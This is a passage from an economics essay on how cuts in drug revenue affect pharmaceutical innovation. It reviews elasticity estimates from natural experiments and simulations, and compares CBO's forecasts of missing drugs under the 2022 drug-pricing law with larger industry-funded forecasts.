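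The upper figure, 0.58, applies to a loss of American revenue measured as a percentage of worldwide revenue. If only American revenue matters, a 10 percent fall in American revenue reduces new drugs by 2.3 percent, the same as a 10 percent fall in revenue everywhere. That American loss is 4 percent of worldwide revenue, and 2.3 divided by 4 is 0.58. Multiplying 0.58 by the 10 percent fall in American revenue would predict 5.8 percent fewer new drugs, two and a half times the correct reduction. Filson and colleagues' summary lists the figure as an elasticity with respect to US revenue, which could lead a forecaster to make this mistake.

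If a dollar earned abroad encourages as much drug research as one earned in the United States, a 10 percent fall in American revenue reduces new drugs by only 0.9 percent. The true reduction is probably between 0.9 and 2.3 percent. Filson and colleagues cite an estimate that 64 to 78 percent of worldwide drug profits come from the United States, because American prices are higher. If research depends on profit, a 10 percent fall in American revenue would mean 1.5 to 1.8 percent fewer new drugs.

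### New insurance coverage

Changes in insurance can alter revenue much faster than aging does. Congress created Medicare Part D in 2003, and coverage began in 2006. It increased demand for Alzheimer's drugs, for instance, far more than for contraceptives. In *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D* (2008, final version 2013), Blume-Kohout and Sood tracked 49 drug classes from 1998 to 2010 and tested whether companies' research grew more in classes where Medicare patients make up a large share of the market.

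Drug research responded quickly. Compared with the earlier trend, the number of drugs entering phase 1 trials was 26 percent higher in 2004 and 2005, 33 percent higher in the next two years, and 51 percent higher from 2008 to 2010. Those increases correspond to elasticities of 2.4 to 4.7. For new drugs reaching the market between 2008 and 2010, the elasticity was 2.8. The blog Healthcare Economist reports a p-value of 0.013 for that last estimate, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

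Developing a drug takes over a decade, so most drugs launched by 2010 must have been in development before Congress passed the law. The 2.8 therefore probably reflects companies finishing projects they would otherwise have dropped, or finishing them sooner, rather than discovering new drugs. That response can be large at first and then fade as the half-finished projects run out.

*Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy*, a later study of drug laws in *PLOS ONE*, supports the same result, but more weakly. It compares pharmaceutical with non-pharmaceutical innovation in four-year windows around the 2003 law. The difference was indistinguishable from zero for 2002 to 2005 and positive for 2004 to 2007. The 2008 financial crisis made the later windows too noisy to interpret.

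Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) examined three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government took over most of the cost of injury claims for several childhood vaccines. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare began to pay for flu shots in full. Finkelstein found that new clinical trials of vaccines against the six affected diseases rose 2.5-fold, compared with vaccines against other diseases. For each extra dollar of expected annual revenue, companies invested about 6 cents more a year.

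The increase in trials is hard to express as an elasticity. Hepatitis B vaccination rose from almost nothing to 90 percent, and a rise from zero is an infinite percentage increase. Filson and colleagues instead measure each change against the average of the values before and after, and get elasticities of 0.44 for hepatitis B and 14.33 for flu. Dubois and colleagues cite 2.75 for the same study. These estimates are too unreliable to use in a forecast, but the increase in trials is solid evidence that companies respond to expected revenue.

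Finkelstein found no increase in preclinical trials or patent filings, which reflect earlier stages of research, but the data for those stages were poorer, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. *Market Size and Research*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, likewise reports no causal relationship between the size of the Medicare market and biomedical research in the decade after Part D began. *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation*, another working paper from the bureau, finds that Part D did increase the development of biotechnology products, mostly for diseases that already had several treatments. Revenue seems to have its clearest effect on whether companies take existing ideas through trials. University scientists do much of the early research and are funded mainly by public grants, so it isn't surprising that a bigger drug market made little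 difference to them.

Another insurance expansion, the Affordable Care Act of 2010, made more than 12 million Americans newly eligible for Medicaid. Garthwaite, Sachs and Stern (2021), in *Which Markets (Don't) Drive Pharmaceutical Innovation?*, examined almost 58,000 clinical trials that began between 2004 and 2016. They compared trials for diseases common among the newly eligible with trials for other diseases and found no measurable increase in phase 1 trials, phase 3 trials or trials of new uses for existing drugs. The expansion added about as many prescriptions as Part D had, so prescription volume can't explain why research responded differently.

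Medicaid's low prices probably explain why its expansion had no detectable effect on drug research. After rebates, Medicaid paid on average 35 percent of what Medicare paid for top-selling drugs in 2017, and for a quarter of them it paid 5 percent or less. An extra Medicaid prescription brings in little money, so the expansion may have raised revenue too little for a response to be detectable. Cutting Medicaid's already low prices should therefore reduce innovation less than the same percentage cut in Medicare. This applies directly to the most-favored-nation agreements, in which 26 companies have promised Medicaid lower prices.

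Since 2016, China's government has negotiated lower prices for new drugs and, in return, covered them under public insurance. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found that the drugs' revenue rose despite the price cuts, because many more patients could afford them. Compared with vaccines, which Chinese public insurance doesn't cover, trials of drugs new to the world rose by 0.56 per disease per year, from an average of 0.18 before the policy. The data run from 2013 to 2023 and so include the pandemic, when vaccine research was highly unusual, so I would not read much into the exact size of the increase. But the direction fits the model, in which companies respond to expected profit and a lower price reduces research only if it reduces profit.

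### Simulated companies

There have been few large price cuts in the American market, so economists also use structural models, which simulate how companies would decide under different rules. In Abbott and Vernon's (2007) model of single projects, each simulated company draws development costs, chances of success and future revenue from realistic ranges and starts a phase 1 trial if the project's present value is positive. Filson and colleagues interpret these results as showing that trial starts fall with an elasticity of about 0.4 for price cuts of 10 to 25 percent and close to 1 for cuts of 40 to 50 percent.

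These are price elasticities, and they need converting before anyone can compare them with the others. When a price falls, people buy somewhat more, which offsets part of the revenue loss. Abbott and Vernon assumed that a 10 percent price cut raises sales volume by 3 percent, so revenue falls by about 7 percent. Dividing the price elasticity by 0.7 gives the revenue elasticity:

$$\frac{0.4}{0.7} \approx 0.6 \qquad\qquad \frac{1.0}{0.7} \approx 1.4$$

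The divisor of 0.7 is accurate only for small price cuts. If demand responds at the same rate throughout, a 50 percent price cut reduces revenue by 38 percent, and dividing a 50 percent fall in trials by 38 percent gives 1.3. The conversion also depends on patients noticing the lower price. A Medicare patient who has already reached the annual cap on out-of-pocket costs pays nothing at either price. If no one buys more after the cut, revenue falls by the same percentage as the price, and no conversion is needed.

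Darren Filson's 2012 model simulates a whole class of competing drugs over many decades. Companies in the model predict how many rivals they will face. In the basic version, 10 percent more patients lead in the long run to 10 percent more revenue and about 10 percent more new drugs, an elasticity of 1.

Abbott and Vernon's model leaves out competition and Filson's includes it, but neither model is evidence that its own assumptions are right. In Filson's model, the largest effects are on early discovery research, because a company that already has a promising candidate has paid for the discovery and will usually carry on. The natural experiments found most of the response in clinical trials and little in earlier research, but they measured earlier research largely through academic work and patents, which are poor guides to companies' discovery spending. Nobody has yet measured that spending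 well enough to settle which stage responds more.

CBO also built a simulation as an alternative to using an elasticity from the literature. Filson and colleagues calculate that the simulation's results imply an elasticity of about 0.45.

### The range of 0.25 to 1.5

| Source of the change in revenue | What the researchers counted | Original estimate | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aging, United States, 1970–2000 | Approved new molecular entities | 4 to 6 | 1 to 1.5 |
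| Population, deaths and income, 14 countries | New chemical entities launched | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.23 for a percentage fall in US revenue |
| Medicare Part D | Phase 1 starts | 2.4 to 4.7 | Short-run figure |
| Medicare Part D | New drug launches | 2.8 | Short-run figure |
| Simulated price cuts of 10–25 percent | Phase 1 starts | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Simulated price cuts of 40–50 percent | Phase 1 starts | 1 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
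| Simulated growth in patient numbers | New drugs in the long run | 1 | 1 |

Filson and colleagues conclude that the long-run elasticity of innovation with respect to American revenue typically lies between 0.25 and 1.5, so a 10 percent fall in revenue would mean 2.5 to 15 percent less innovation. They chose this range by judgment rather than by a formula for weighting the studies. They used the converted figures for Acemoglu and Linn, which set the top of the range, and raised the estimate implied by CBO's simulation because they think several of its assumptions bias it downward. They excluded the 2.8 estimate from Part D because they consider it a short-run response.

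That last decision relies on Filson's 2012 model. In one scenario, every country abandons price controls, and the number of research programs almost triples before settling about 50 percent above its old level. The initial increase is about four times the lasting one. Dividing 2.8 by four gives 0.7, in the middle of the range. This is only a rough check, since abolishing all price controls is a much larger change than Part D. Still, a temporary burst of research after a new law is plausible, and the timing of the Part D launches also suggests one.

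The bottom of the range is essentially Dubois and colleagues' estimate of 0.23, but for a percentage fall in American revenue, their study supports at most 0.23 and perhaps as little as 0.09. The range is therefore most reliable when the forecaster first expresses the loss as a share of worldwide revenue. A 4 percent loss of worldwide revenue implies 1 to 6 percent fewer new drugs. The FDA approves about fifty a year, so that would be between half a drug and three drugs fewer each year.

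Some of the funding for this research comes from drug companies, which have a stake in the results. The USC Schaeffer Center, whose donors include the pharmaceutical industry, paid for the 2025 review. Pfizer gave research support to the Toulouse institute where Dubois and Paul Seabright worked. They and two coauthors produced the 0.23 estimate, the lowest of the main ones. A reader therefore can't simply discount every study with industry money behind it, because that would also exclude the estimate least convenient to the industry.

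*The Relationship Between Biopharma R&D Investment and Expected Returns* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, raises more useful doubts. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, helped fund it. ITIF points out that the main studies use data from 2010 or earlier, and that trials have become more complex and expensive since. The studies also do not explicitly examine how revenue affects post-approval trials, which may respond strongly to a price control that starts late in a drug's life. And investors compare drug projects with other investments, so a project with a positive expected return can still lose its funding to software. Shifts between drug classes would not reveal this effect, and neither would most simulations. It would make the whole industry's elasticity higher than the natural experiments suggest, while the movement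 of projects between drug classes makes it lower.

### What moves the number

The size of the price cut probably matters most. In Abbott and Vernon's simulation, the elasticity is more than twice as high for large price cuts as for small ones, because large cuts also stop projects that used to be comfortably profitable. If the price only covers manufacturing, there is no profit and research ends, even though companies still earn revenue.

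Filson and colleagues also argue that very small price cuts should have almost no effect on research. A company that has chosen the most profitable price loses little by lowering it slightly, since extra sales nearly make up for the lower price. This doesn't fit well with the assumption behind the 0.7 conversion, that a 10 percent price cut brings only 3 percent more sales. If that were true, the company would lose money from the first dollar of the cut, and its original price couldn't have been the most profitable one. Small cuts may still have small effects, but the reason would be that few projects are close to breaking even.

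Most of the natural experiments involved growing markets, whereas a price control shrinks them. Companies may not respond equally in both directions, because a large enough cut can eliminate all profit, while an increase of the same percentage has no comparable effect. Price changes also affect profit differently from changes in patient numbers. If manufacturing, distribution and marketing take half of revenue, 10 percent more patients bring roughly 10 percent more profit, since the costs grow too. But a 10 percent price cut with unchanged sales and costs reduces profit by 20 percent. An elasticity estimated from population aging could then understate the effect of a price control by half. If costs are only a tenth of revenue, the same price cut reduces profit by 11 percent, so the understatement is small.

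In Filson's model, companies cut research sharply when a price control arrives, then restore some of it as they realize that they will face fewer rivals later. Trial counts from the first few years after a law could therefore overstate the permanent loss.

The result also depends on how easily rivals can enter a field. If only a few companies know how to develop a certain kind of drug, they earn more than they need to justify the research. A modest price cut lowers their profits but leaves every project worth doing, so the elasticity is zero. In a field that anyone can enter, companies keep starting projects until the last one barely breaks even, so any price cut eliminates some. Filson and colleagues consider it an open question how common barriers to entry are.

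Filson's simulations also show that price controls reduce innovation less when they let better drugs earn higher markups. Medicare's negotiators adjust their offers for how well a drug works, which should help. The worst results in the model come in drug classes with few patients or poor scientific prospects, where companies have so few projects that American price controls can stop research completely. The 2022 law protects some of these classes by exempting drugs that treat only rare diseases, but it does not protect classes for common diseases where researchers have few promising ideas.

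## How the Congressional Budget Office forecasts missing drugs

In 2019, CBO estimated how many new drugs would be lost under H.R. 3 by multiplying three numbers. It expected the bill to cut worldwide revenue from new drugs by 19 percent, chose an elasticity of 0.53 after reading the published studies, and assumed that the FDA would otherwise approve 300 new drugs a decade. The result is a loss of about 30 drugs a decade. It expected a loss of only 8 in the first decade, because drugs take years to develop.

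*Limitations of CBO's Simulation Model of New Drug Development as a Tool for Policymakers* (Cookson and Hitch, 2022) calls those estimates surprisingly low for so large a cut. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, commissioned the critique. CBO had abandoned the method by then. Since 2021 it has simulated how a drug company decides what to develop, and it calculates the elasticity from that simulation instead of using it as an input.

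### Three decisions

*CBO's Simulation Model of New Drug Development* (Adams, 2021) models the drug industry as a single company. Before each clinical phase, the company decides whether to continue developing a drug. It ignores money it has already spent, because stopping won't recover it.

Let $R$ be the drug's lifetime revenue if it reaches the market, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ the chances of getting through each phase, and $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ the costs of the phases. All amounts are present values at the launch date. The company enters phase 3 if

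$$p_3 R > C_3$$

If that condition fails, the company stops and loses nothing more. Reaching phase 3 is therefore worth $V_3 = \max(p_3 R - C_3,\ 0)$. The company enters phase 2 if

$$p_2\,E[V_3] > C_2$$

where $E$ means the average over everything the company might have learned by then. Being ready for phase 2 is worth $V_2 = \max(p_2\,E[V_3] - C_2,\ 0)$, and the company enters phase 1 if

$$p_1\,E[V_2] > C_1$$

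A hypothetical pill must pass three trial phases, which cost $30 million, $100 million and $400 million and have success rates of 60, 40 and 60 percent. Before phase 3, the company will learn whether the pill is strong, with lifetime revenue of $2 billion, or weak, with $500 million. It considers the two equally likely. A weak pill isn't worth a phase 3 trial, because 60 percent of $500 million is less than the $400 million cost. A strong one has an expected profit of $800 million after the cost of the trial, so reaching phase 3 is worth $400 million on average.

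If a price control cuts the revenue of best-selling drugs by 20 percent, a strong pill would earn $1.6 billion, and a weak one would sell too little for the rule to apply.

| Expected gain from entering, $ million | Before the price cut | After the price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 3, strong pill | 0.6 × 2,000 − 400 = 800 | 0.6 × 1,600 − 400 = 560 |
| Phase 2 | 0.4 × 400 − 100 = 60 | 0.4 × 280 − 100 = 12 |
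| Phase 1 | 0.6 × 60 − 30 = 6 | 0.6 × 12 − 30 = −23 |

The company no longer starts phase 1. A 20 percent cut in the strong pill's revenue removed 80 percent of the gain from entering phase 2, because trial costs stayed the same. But if the pill had already passed phase 1 when the rule arrived, the company would have continued, and the drug could still have reached the market. This is why the model predicts almost no missing drugs at first.

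The company's option to skip phase 3 for a weak pill also matters. Without that option, reaching phase 3 would be worth only $350 million, and phase 1 wouldn't be worth starting even if there were no price cut.

### Where the numbers come from

The simulation repeats these decisions for many imaginary drug candidates, year after year. CBO based the candidates' revenue on what Medicare Part D paid for brand-name drugs between 2010 and 2018, after rebates, and scaled it up to worldwide sales. For costs, it used a survey of drug companies by DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, in which the average drug cost $25 million in phase 1, $59 million in phase 2 and $255 million in phase 3, not counting the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

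The revenue and cost data cover different drugs, and both leave out the candidates that companies rejected. CBO infers the missing information from the entry rule. If a company developed a drug that was expensive to develop, it must have expected high revenue, and if it developed a drug with low revenue, the trials must have been cheap. CBO can then use the share of candidates that enter each phase to estimate how costs and revenue are related across all candidates, including the rejected ones.

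CBO had no data on that share, so it assumed that companies enter phase 1 with 10 percent of available candidates, phase 2 with 20 percent and phase 3 with 90 percent. Adams says CBO chose these numbers mostly because they gave feasible results. The percentages affect how many candidates are near break-even, which determines how many a price control eliminates. Adams varied them by about ten percentage points when testing how uncertain the results were.

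### The forecast for a cut like H.R. 3

Adams ran the model on a policy resembling H.R. 3. The policy reduces expected returns by 25 percent for the most lucrative drugs and by 15 percent for those that barely make the top fifth, and does not change them for the other four fifths. The number of drugs entering phase 3 immediately falls by 0.6 percent, phase 2 by 3 percent and phase 1 by 4 percent.

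Approvals respond much more slowly. They are 0.5 percent lower in the first decade, 5 percent in the second and 8 percent in the third. *CBO: Proposed Medicare pricing plan could curb drug development* (Craven, 2021) puts the corresponding numbers of missing drugs at 2, 23 and 34. Together, the three immediate reductions account for almost all of the 8 percent, since 0.994 × 0.97 × 0.96 is about 0.926, a fall of 7.4 percent.

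The estimate is very imprecise. In the middle two thirds of the simulations, between 21 and 59 drugs were missing in the third decade, and Adams expects the real range to be wider because the model may be wrong. Approvals also vary so much from year to year that in some years more drugs could appear with the policy than without it.

In January 2022, CBO extended the model to include decisions about preclinical research, the FDA's accelerated approval route, and the higher cost of raising money when a company earns less. The estimated long-run loss of new drugs rose from 8 to 10 percent. The 2019 method also gave 10 percent, but CBO has since raised the number of drugs it expects without the policy from 30 a year to 44, the average for 2015 to 2019. A 10 percent loss therefore means 44 missing drugs per decade instead of 30.

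### The forecast for the 2022 law

CBO assessed several versions of the legislation that became the Inflation Reduction Act. The first was the Build Back Better Act, which passed the House in November 2021 but never became law.

| CBO estimate | Policy | Missing drugs over 30 years | By decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Build Back Better Act | 10 | 1, 4, 5 |
| July 2022, first version | Senate draft | about 10 | |
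| July 2022, corrected | Senate draft | about 15 | |
| September 2022 | Law as enacted | 13 | 1, 5, 7 |

All four figures compare with the roughly 1,300 new drugs that CBO expects over the 30 years. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Subtitle I of Reconciliation Recommendations for Prescription Drug Legislation* (2022) explains that the estimate rose from 10 to 15 because the first figure had inadvertently left out some effects of the bill's wording. The estimate later fell to 13, probably because the final law dropped the inflation rebates on commercial sales and so takes less money from drug companies.

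In a letter to House Republicans, CBO (2023) said it based its estimate of 13 missing drugs on an expected 1 to 3 percent reduction in worldwide revenue from new drugs under the law. It expected the reduction to be this small because companies can adjust the prices of future drugs, negotiated prices take effect only after a drug has been on the market for about a decade, and negotiation applies only to Medicare.

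The first reason is hard to reconcile with another part of the letter. The House Budget Committee (2023) had asked how companies could raise launch prices if they already charge as much as buyers will pay. CBO answered that list prices would rise but rebates would rise with them, so prices after rebates would hardly change in Part D and the commercial market. If so, higher launch prices would bring in little extra money at first. They could still help a company later, because Part D's inflation rule is based on the price before rebates to insurers. A company that starts with a high list price and a large rebate can shrink the rebate over the years and collect more without paying a penalty.

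CBO forecasts few missing drugs mainly because it expects a small revenue loss. In the third decade, it expects 7 missing drugs out of about 430, or 1.6 percent. With a revenue loss of 1 to 3 percent, that implies an elasticity of between 0.5 and 1.6. This is not low compared with the range of 0.25 to 1.5 in Filson and colleagues' review. Even a 3 percent revenue loss and an elasticity of 1.5 would mean only about 20 missing drugs a decade in the long run. Anyone defending the rival forecasts of well over 100 missing drugs therefore has to argue mainly that CBO underestimates the revenue loss.

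If anything, the revenue loss now looks smaller, because CBO reported lower savings and higher drug use in July 2026 and the exemption for rare-disease drugs is wider. With current figures, the same model would probably give fewer than 13 missing drugs, unless companies expect tougher rules.

### Objections to the model

The 2021 version begins at phase 1 and takes the supply of candidates as given, so it misses any fall in that supply caused by lower revenue discouraging laboratory research. The version with preclinical decisions, which CBO had finished before it assessed the 2022 law, accounts for this. In it, the policy resembling H.R. 3 reduces the number of drugs entering preclinical development by 1.5 percent, or 2.5 percent for those on the accelerated route. This is smaller than the fall in phase 1 trials, whereas Filson's simulation found the largest effects in early discovery, the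 stage with the least data.

The simulated company's revenue forecast before phase 3 is also unrelated to its forecast before phase 2, so a drug that looks worthless in one phase can look like a best seller in the next. Real companies learn gradually, and good results in phase 2 make good results in phase 3 more likely. Adams concedes that the assumption is unrealistic but says it makes the model much simpler. A more realistic assumption might not increase the estimated losses. In one check, Adams gave the company an additional signal about how profitable a drug would be, and the policy's effect shrank.

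The published simulation also differs from the 2022 law because it cuts revenue for drugs that companies expect, at the start of phase 3, to be top sellers, while Medicare picks drugs that have actually become top sellers. A candidate with a 5 percent chance of earning $10 billion and a 95 percent chance of earning $200 million has an expected revenue of $690 million. If that leaves it outside the top fifth, the simulated policy would take nothing from it. A price control on actual top sellers that took 25 percent of the $10 billion would reduce the candidate's expected revenue by $125 million, or 18 percent. Many candidates near break-even could be like this, so the simulation probably understates the number that companies would drop.

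Cookson and Hitch object most strongly to the model's entry rule, under which a company goes ahead with any drug whose expected return is above its cost, however slightly. They write that real companies want a multiple of their investment and choose among many projects at once. In a later critique, the Office of Health Economics, the London research organization where both worked, adds that nobody would invest for a return of 0.1 percent when the stock market earns 7 percent. This misreads the model, because CBO discounts revenue and adds interest to development costs at the industry's average cost of capital, 8.6 percent in the latest version. A project that just breaks even in the model therefore earns its investors about 8.6 percent a year.

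A better version of the objection is that 8.6 percent is an average, and small biotechnology companies, which now start much of the industry's research, have a higher cost of capital than large ones. Adams found that a higher cost of capital makes the policy's effect larger, so a model with one average company may miss some of the projects that small companies would abandon.

In an open letter, *Investors and executives urge the Congressional Budget Office to adopt changes*, investors made the related argument that CBO should model discounted profits instead of revenue. They have money at stake, but the distinction matters because a price cut takes a larger percentage of profit than of revenue. The 2021 version of CBO's model partly accounted for this. It inferred companies' expected earnings from which drugs they chose to develop, and those choices reflect costs that CBO can't observe. CBO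 has not shown how well the inference captures those costs.

### The rebuilt model

In December 2023, CBO called for new research on how lower expected profits affect different types of drugs, such as pills and biologics, how policies change the diseases that companies target, and how fewer new drugs would affect patients' health. In a letter to the House Republicans the next day, CBO gave one piece of evidence that its model was about right. The share of venture capital going to drug companies had not fallen since the law passed and had been trending upward. This is weak evidence because a share can rise while the total falls, and the data didn't separate early-stage research from the rest.

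CBO then rebuilt much of the model. *CBO's Model of Drug Development* (Adams 2025) describes a version in which a company's expectations in one phase are related to its expectations in the next, which answers the complaint about forgetfulness. The company also considers how many competitors a drug has, whether patients swallow it or receive it by infusion, and whether it is a biologic. CBO could use this version to estimate whether the 2022 law pushes companies from pills toward biologics. The old model couldn't show this because it gave one figure for all drugs.

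The new model also replaces Part D payments with total US sales from 2008 to 2023, and the assumed entry shares of 10, 20 and 90 percent with records of real drug candidates from 2000 to 2022. That removes one of the weakest parts of the old model, but the new cost data are questionable. They come from companies' financial reports, which gave research spending for fewer than one in five of the drugs approved between 2009 and 2018, and the Office of Health Economics notes that small companies and rare-disease drugs are overrepresented.

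CBO's definition of success could also make drug research look more sensitive to revenue and costs than it is. In phases 1 and 2, CBO counts a drug as successful if the company completes a trial, whatever the result. Suppose a completed phase 2 trial shows that a drug doesn't work, so the company abandons it. CBO's data would include a successful phase 2 and a decision not to enter phase 3. Because the model doesn't include the trial's result, it would tend to attribute the decision to low revenue or high costs.

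The rebuilt 2025 model is a step backward in one respect, because it leaves out preclinical research. *CBO's Recent Appeals for New Research on Health-Related Topics* (Hayford, April 2024) still listed preclinical research among the decisions that CBO models. CBO can estimate a policy's effect on early research separately and feed it into the model, but it hasn't published such an estimate for a price control.

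The Office of Health Economics credits CBO with improving its model by accounting for drugs' characteristics and the link between development phases, and by using new revenue data. It still objects to CBO's use of a single representative company, a break-even rule and project-by-project decisions, and to average estimates that don't show how uncertain they are. It also criticizes CBO for assuming a constant 44 approvals a year when approvals have been rising since at least 2005. That assumption affects the number of missing drugs but not the percentage. A 10 percent loss would be 3 drugs in a year like 2011, which had 30 approvals, and about 6 in a year like 2018, which had 59.

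The most important remaining objection to CBO's model is that it counts only new drugs. In 2024 the FDA's drug center approved 50 of them, along with 144 changes to existing drugs that needed a review of clinical evidence, such as use for another disease or in children. CBO's count would include none of those 144 changes. A price control that starts nine years after launch reduces the incentive to run these late trials, so the 13 missing drugs are only part of the research that the law could discourage. CBO acknowledges this gap and has asked for research to help fill it. The model also doesn't measure effects on health, so it counts a minor variant of an existing pill the same as a cure.

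CBO has not released results showing how much the rebuilt model changes its forecasts. In 2025 Adams still listed a comparison with the old model among the next steps, and the Office of Health Economics complains that there is no full public paper. The closest CBO has come is a July 2025 letter, *How Changes to Funding for the NIH* (2025). The letter describes the updates as forthcoming and draws on both the 2021 paper and the 2024 slides, so its figures come at most partly from the new model. In one scenario, CBO expects slower FDA reviews to reduce the number of new drugs by about 2 percent in the long run.

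The other scenario is a permanent 10 percent cut in funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, for preclinical research by outside scientists. CBO uses studies of past grants, patents and trials to estimate that such a cut would reduce the number of drug candidates available for phase 1 trials by 4.5 percent after 12 years. The number of new drugs would eventually fall by the same percentage, with 1 fewer in the first decade, 9 fewer in the second and 20 fewer in the third.

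Those 30 drugs are more than twice the 13 that CBO expects the whole 2022 law to prevent. Rachel Sachs, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, has proposed spending part of the savings from lower drug prices on biomedical research, and the version of H.R. 3 before Congress in 2021 set aside more than $10 billion for the NIH. If CBO's estimate also holds for increases in funding, a permanent 10 percent rise in these grants would more than replace the 13 drugs. However, CBO does not know whether the unfunded discoveries are as good as the average one, and most of the replacement drugs would arrive in the third decade.

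## Industry-funded forecasts and why they are larger

In November 2021, Tomas Philipson and Troy Durie of the University of Chicago forecast a much larger loss than CBO's 13 drugs. They predicted that the Build Back Better Act, the House bill that led to the 2022 law, would prevent 135 new drugs by 2039. By their count, CBO expected about five over the same years. They also predicted that companies would spend $663 billion less on research, according to Heartland Daily News' *Medicare Price Control Bill Would Lead to Fewer Cutting Edge Drugs*. More than half of the 27-fold difference between the two forecasts comes from one input, the share of revenue that companies would lose.

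### The Chicago method

Philipson and Durie (2021), in *The Impact of HR 5376 on Antiviral Innovation and Patient Health*, apply their method to the same bill, but only to antiviral drugs. They estimate the percentage of revenue the bill would take and multiply it by 1.54, the average of the elasticities they collected from ten studies. The result is their estimate of the percentage fall in research spending, and they assume the number of new drugs falls by the same percentage. Gilead, which sells HIV drugs, provided "funding and input" for this brief.

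Earlier in 2021 the two economists had applied the method to H.R. 3. They forecast 29 to 60 percent less research spending through 2039 and 167 to 342 fewer drugs, with a middle estimate of 254. Dividing the spending figures by 1.54 gives the revenue losses they assumed, 19 and 39 percent. The 19 percent figure is CBO's estimate for H.R. 3. The 39 percent figure is the midpoint of the 34 to 44 percent range in *Government Scorekeepers Likely Underestimate the Impact of Lower Drug Costs Now Act* (2021), which the consultancy Charles River Associates wrote for PhRMA.

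If that match is not a coincidence, the high end of the forecast rests on a mistake. CBO's 19 percent is a share of worldwide revenue, while the consultants' 39 percent is a share of U.S. brand-name drug sales. If the United States accounts for about half of worldwide sales, a 39 percent loss there is roughly a 20 percent loss worldwide, close to CBO's estimate.

Philipson and Durie's low estimate is 167 fewer new drugs over two decades, while CBO expected 38 fewer. Both start from the same revenue loss and the same baseline of 30 new drugs a year. Part of the gap comes from Philipson and Durie's elasticity, which is 2.9 times the 0.53 that CBO used in 2019. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from timing, because CBO expected little of the reduction to occur in the first decade.

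For the Build Back Better Act, Philipson and Durie expected revenue to fall by 12 percent and research to fall by 1.54 percent for each percent of lost revenue, or 18.5 percent in total. Hyman, Dao and colleagues at Bentley University, who dispute the forecast, report these inputs in *Implications of the Inflation Reduction Act for the biotechnology industry* (2024). If the 135 drugs forecast to be lost are 18.5 percent of the total, Philipson and Durie expected about 730 new drugs by 2039, or 40 a year. That is a third more per year than in their H.R. 3 forecast, so the two results aren't comparable. With 40 drugs a year, their middle estimate for H.R. 3 would have been about 340 lost drugs instead of 254.

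Other writers have since confused the two forecasts. ITIF's *The Inflation Reduction Act Is Negotiating the United States Out of Drug Innovation* (2025) attributes a nearly 45 percent decline in research and the loss of 135 drugs to the bill that became the 2022 law, but the 45 percent figure comes from the forecast for H.R. 3.

### Why 135 and not 5

The table applies the same multiplication to two forecasts, Philipson and Durie's for the House bill and CBO's for the law as enacted. The bill and the law differ, but CBO's forecast through 2039 is about five fewer new drugs under either. The table also has a line for timing, because a new law will mostly not stop drugs already in trials from reaching the market.

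| Input | Philipson and Durie | CBO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of revenue | 12% | 2% (range 1–3%) | 6 |
| Elasticity of innovation | 1.54 | 0.8 (implied) | 1.9 |
| New drugs expected, 2022–2039 | 730 | 790 | 0.9 |
| Share of the long-run effect felt by 2039 | 100% | 40% | 2.5 |
| Missing drugs by 2039 | 135 | 5 | 27 |

If Philipson and Durie had used CBO's revenue loss and kept their other inputs, they would have forecast about 22 fewer drugs. Changing only the elasticity would have given 70, and changing only the timing 54.

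The split between revenue and elasticity is less certain than it looks in the table, because CBO has published a range for the revenue loss and no figure for the elasticity. The elasticity of 0.8 assumes that CBO's long-run loss of 1.6 percent of new drugs comes from a 2 percent loss of revenue. If CBO assumed a 1 percent loss, its elasticity would be about 1.6, and the two sides would agree on elasticity. With a 3 percent loss, revenue accounts for a factor of 4 in the gap between the forecasts and elasticity for a factor of 3. For the House bill, Cookson and Hitch used CBO's older elasticity of 0.45 to infer a revenue loss of 2.6 percent.

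### Twelve percent of revenue

Philipson and Durie estimate a revenue loss of $2.9 trillion through 2039. *The Potential Impacts of the Build Back Better Act's Drug Policies*, published by the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank that opposed the bill, attributes $1.77 trillion of that loss to inflation rebates, $987 billion to negotiation and $138 billion to the redesign of Part D.

CBO expects negotiation to lower prices more than the inflation rebates, the reverse of the Chicago ranking. In *Additional Information About Drug Price Negotiation and CBO's Simulation Model* (2023), it estimates that negotiation will lower Medicare's average net prices in 2031 by 8 percent in Part D and 9 percent in Part B, and that the inflation rebates will lower them by 2 percent. The Chicago figure for rebates averages roughly $100 billion a year, while all Part D spending before manufacturers'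 rebates was about $240 billion in 2022. A figure that large is hard to reach without assuming that companies would have raised prices much faster than inflation for 17 years without the inflation rebates, and that they would not set higher launch prices in response to them.

Medicare's size provides another check on the 12 percent estimate. Philipson's later work puts Medicare's share of American retail drug spending at 30 percent, which is about 15 percent of worldwide sales if the United States accounts for half of them. Companies would have to lose 80 percent of their Medicare revenue for worldwide revenue to fall by 12 percent through Medicare alone. If the 12 percent refers to American revenue, they would have to lose 40 percent. The price cuts CBO projects, about 10 or 11 percent of Medicare's 15 percent, come to 1.6 percent of worldwide revenue, in the middle of CBO's range. Philipson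 and Durie do expect some losses outside Medicare, partly because Medicaid is entitled to the best price a company gives most other buyers. Those losses would have to be several times larger than the losses inside Medicare to close the gap.

The forecasts also count different drugs. CBO's 1 to 3 percent is the loss on new drugs, the loss that matters to a company deciding whether to start a project. A drug that entered phase 1 in 2022 will rarely earn anything before 2030, so much of the revenue through 2039 comes from drugs that were already on sale or in trials when the House voted. Losing that revenue leaves companies with less cash for research but doesn't change what a new project can earn.

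### An average of ten studies

Philipson and Durie average ten studies, but three of them supply two thirds of the total: Acemoglu and Linn, entered at 5, Blume-Kohout and Sood at 2.8, and Finkelstein's vaccine study at 2.75. The other seven average 0.7, and the median of all ten is 1.

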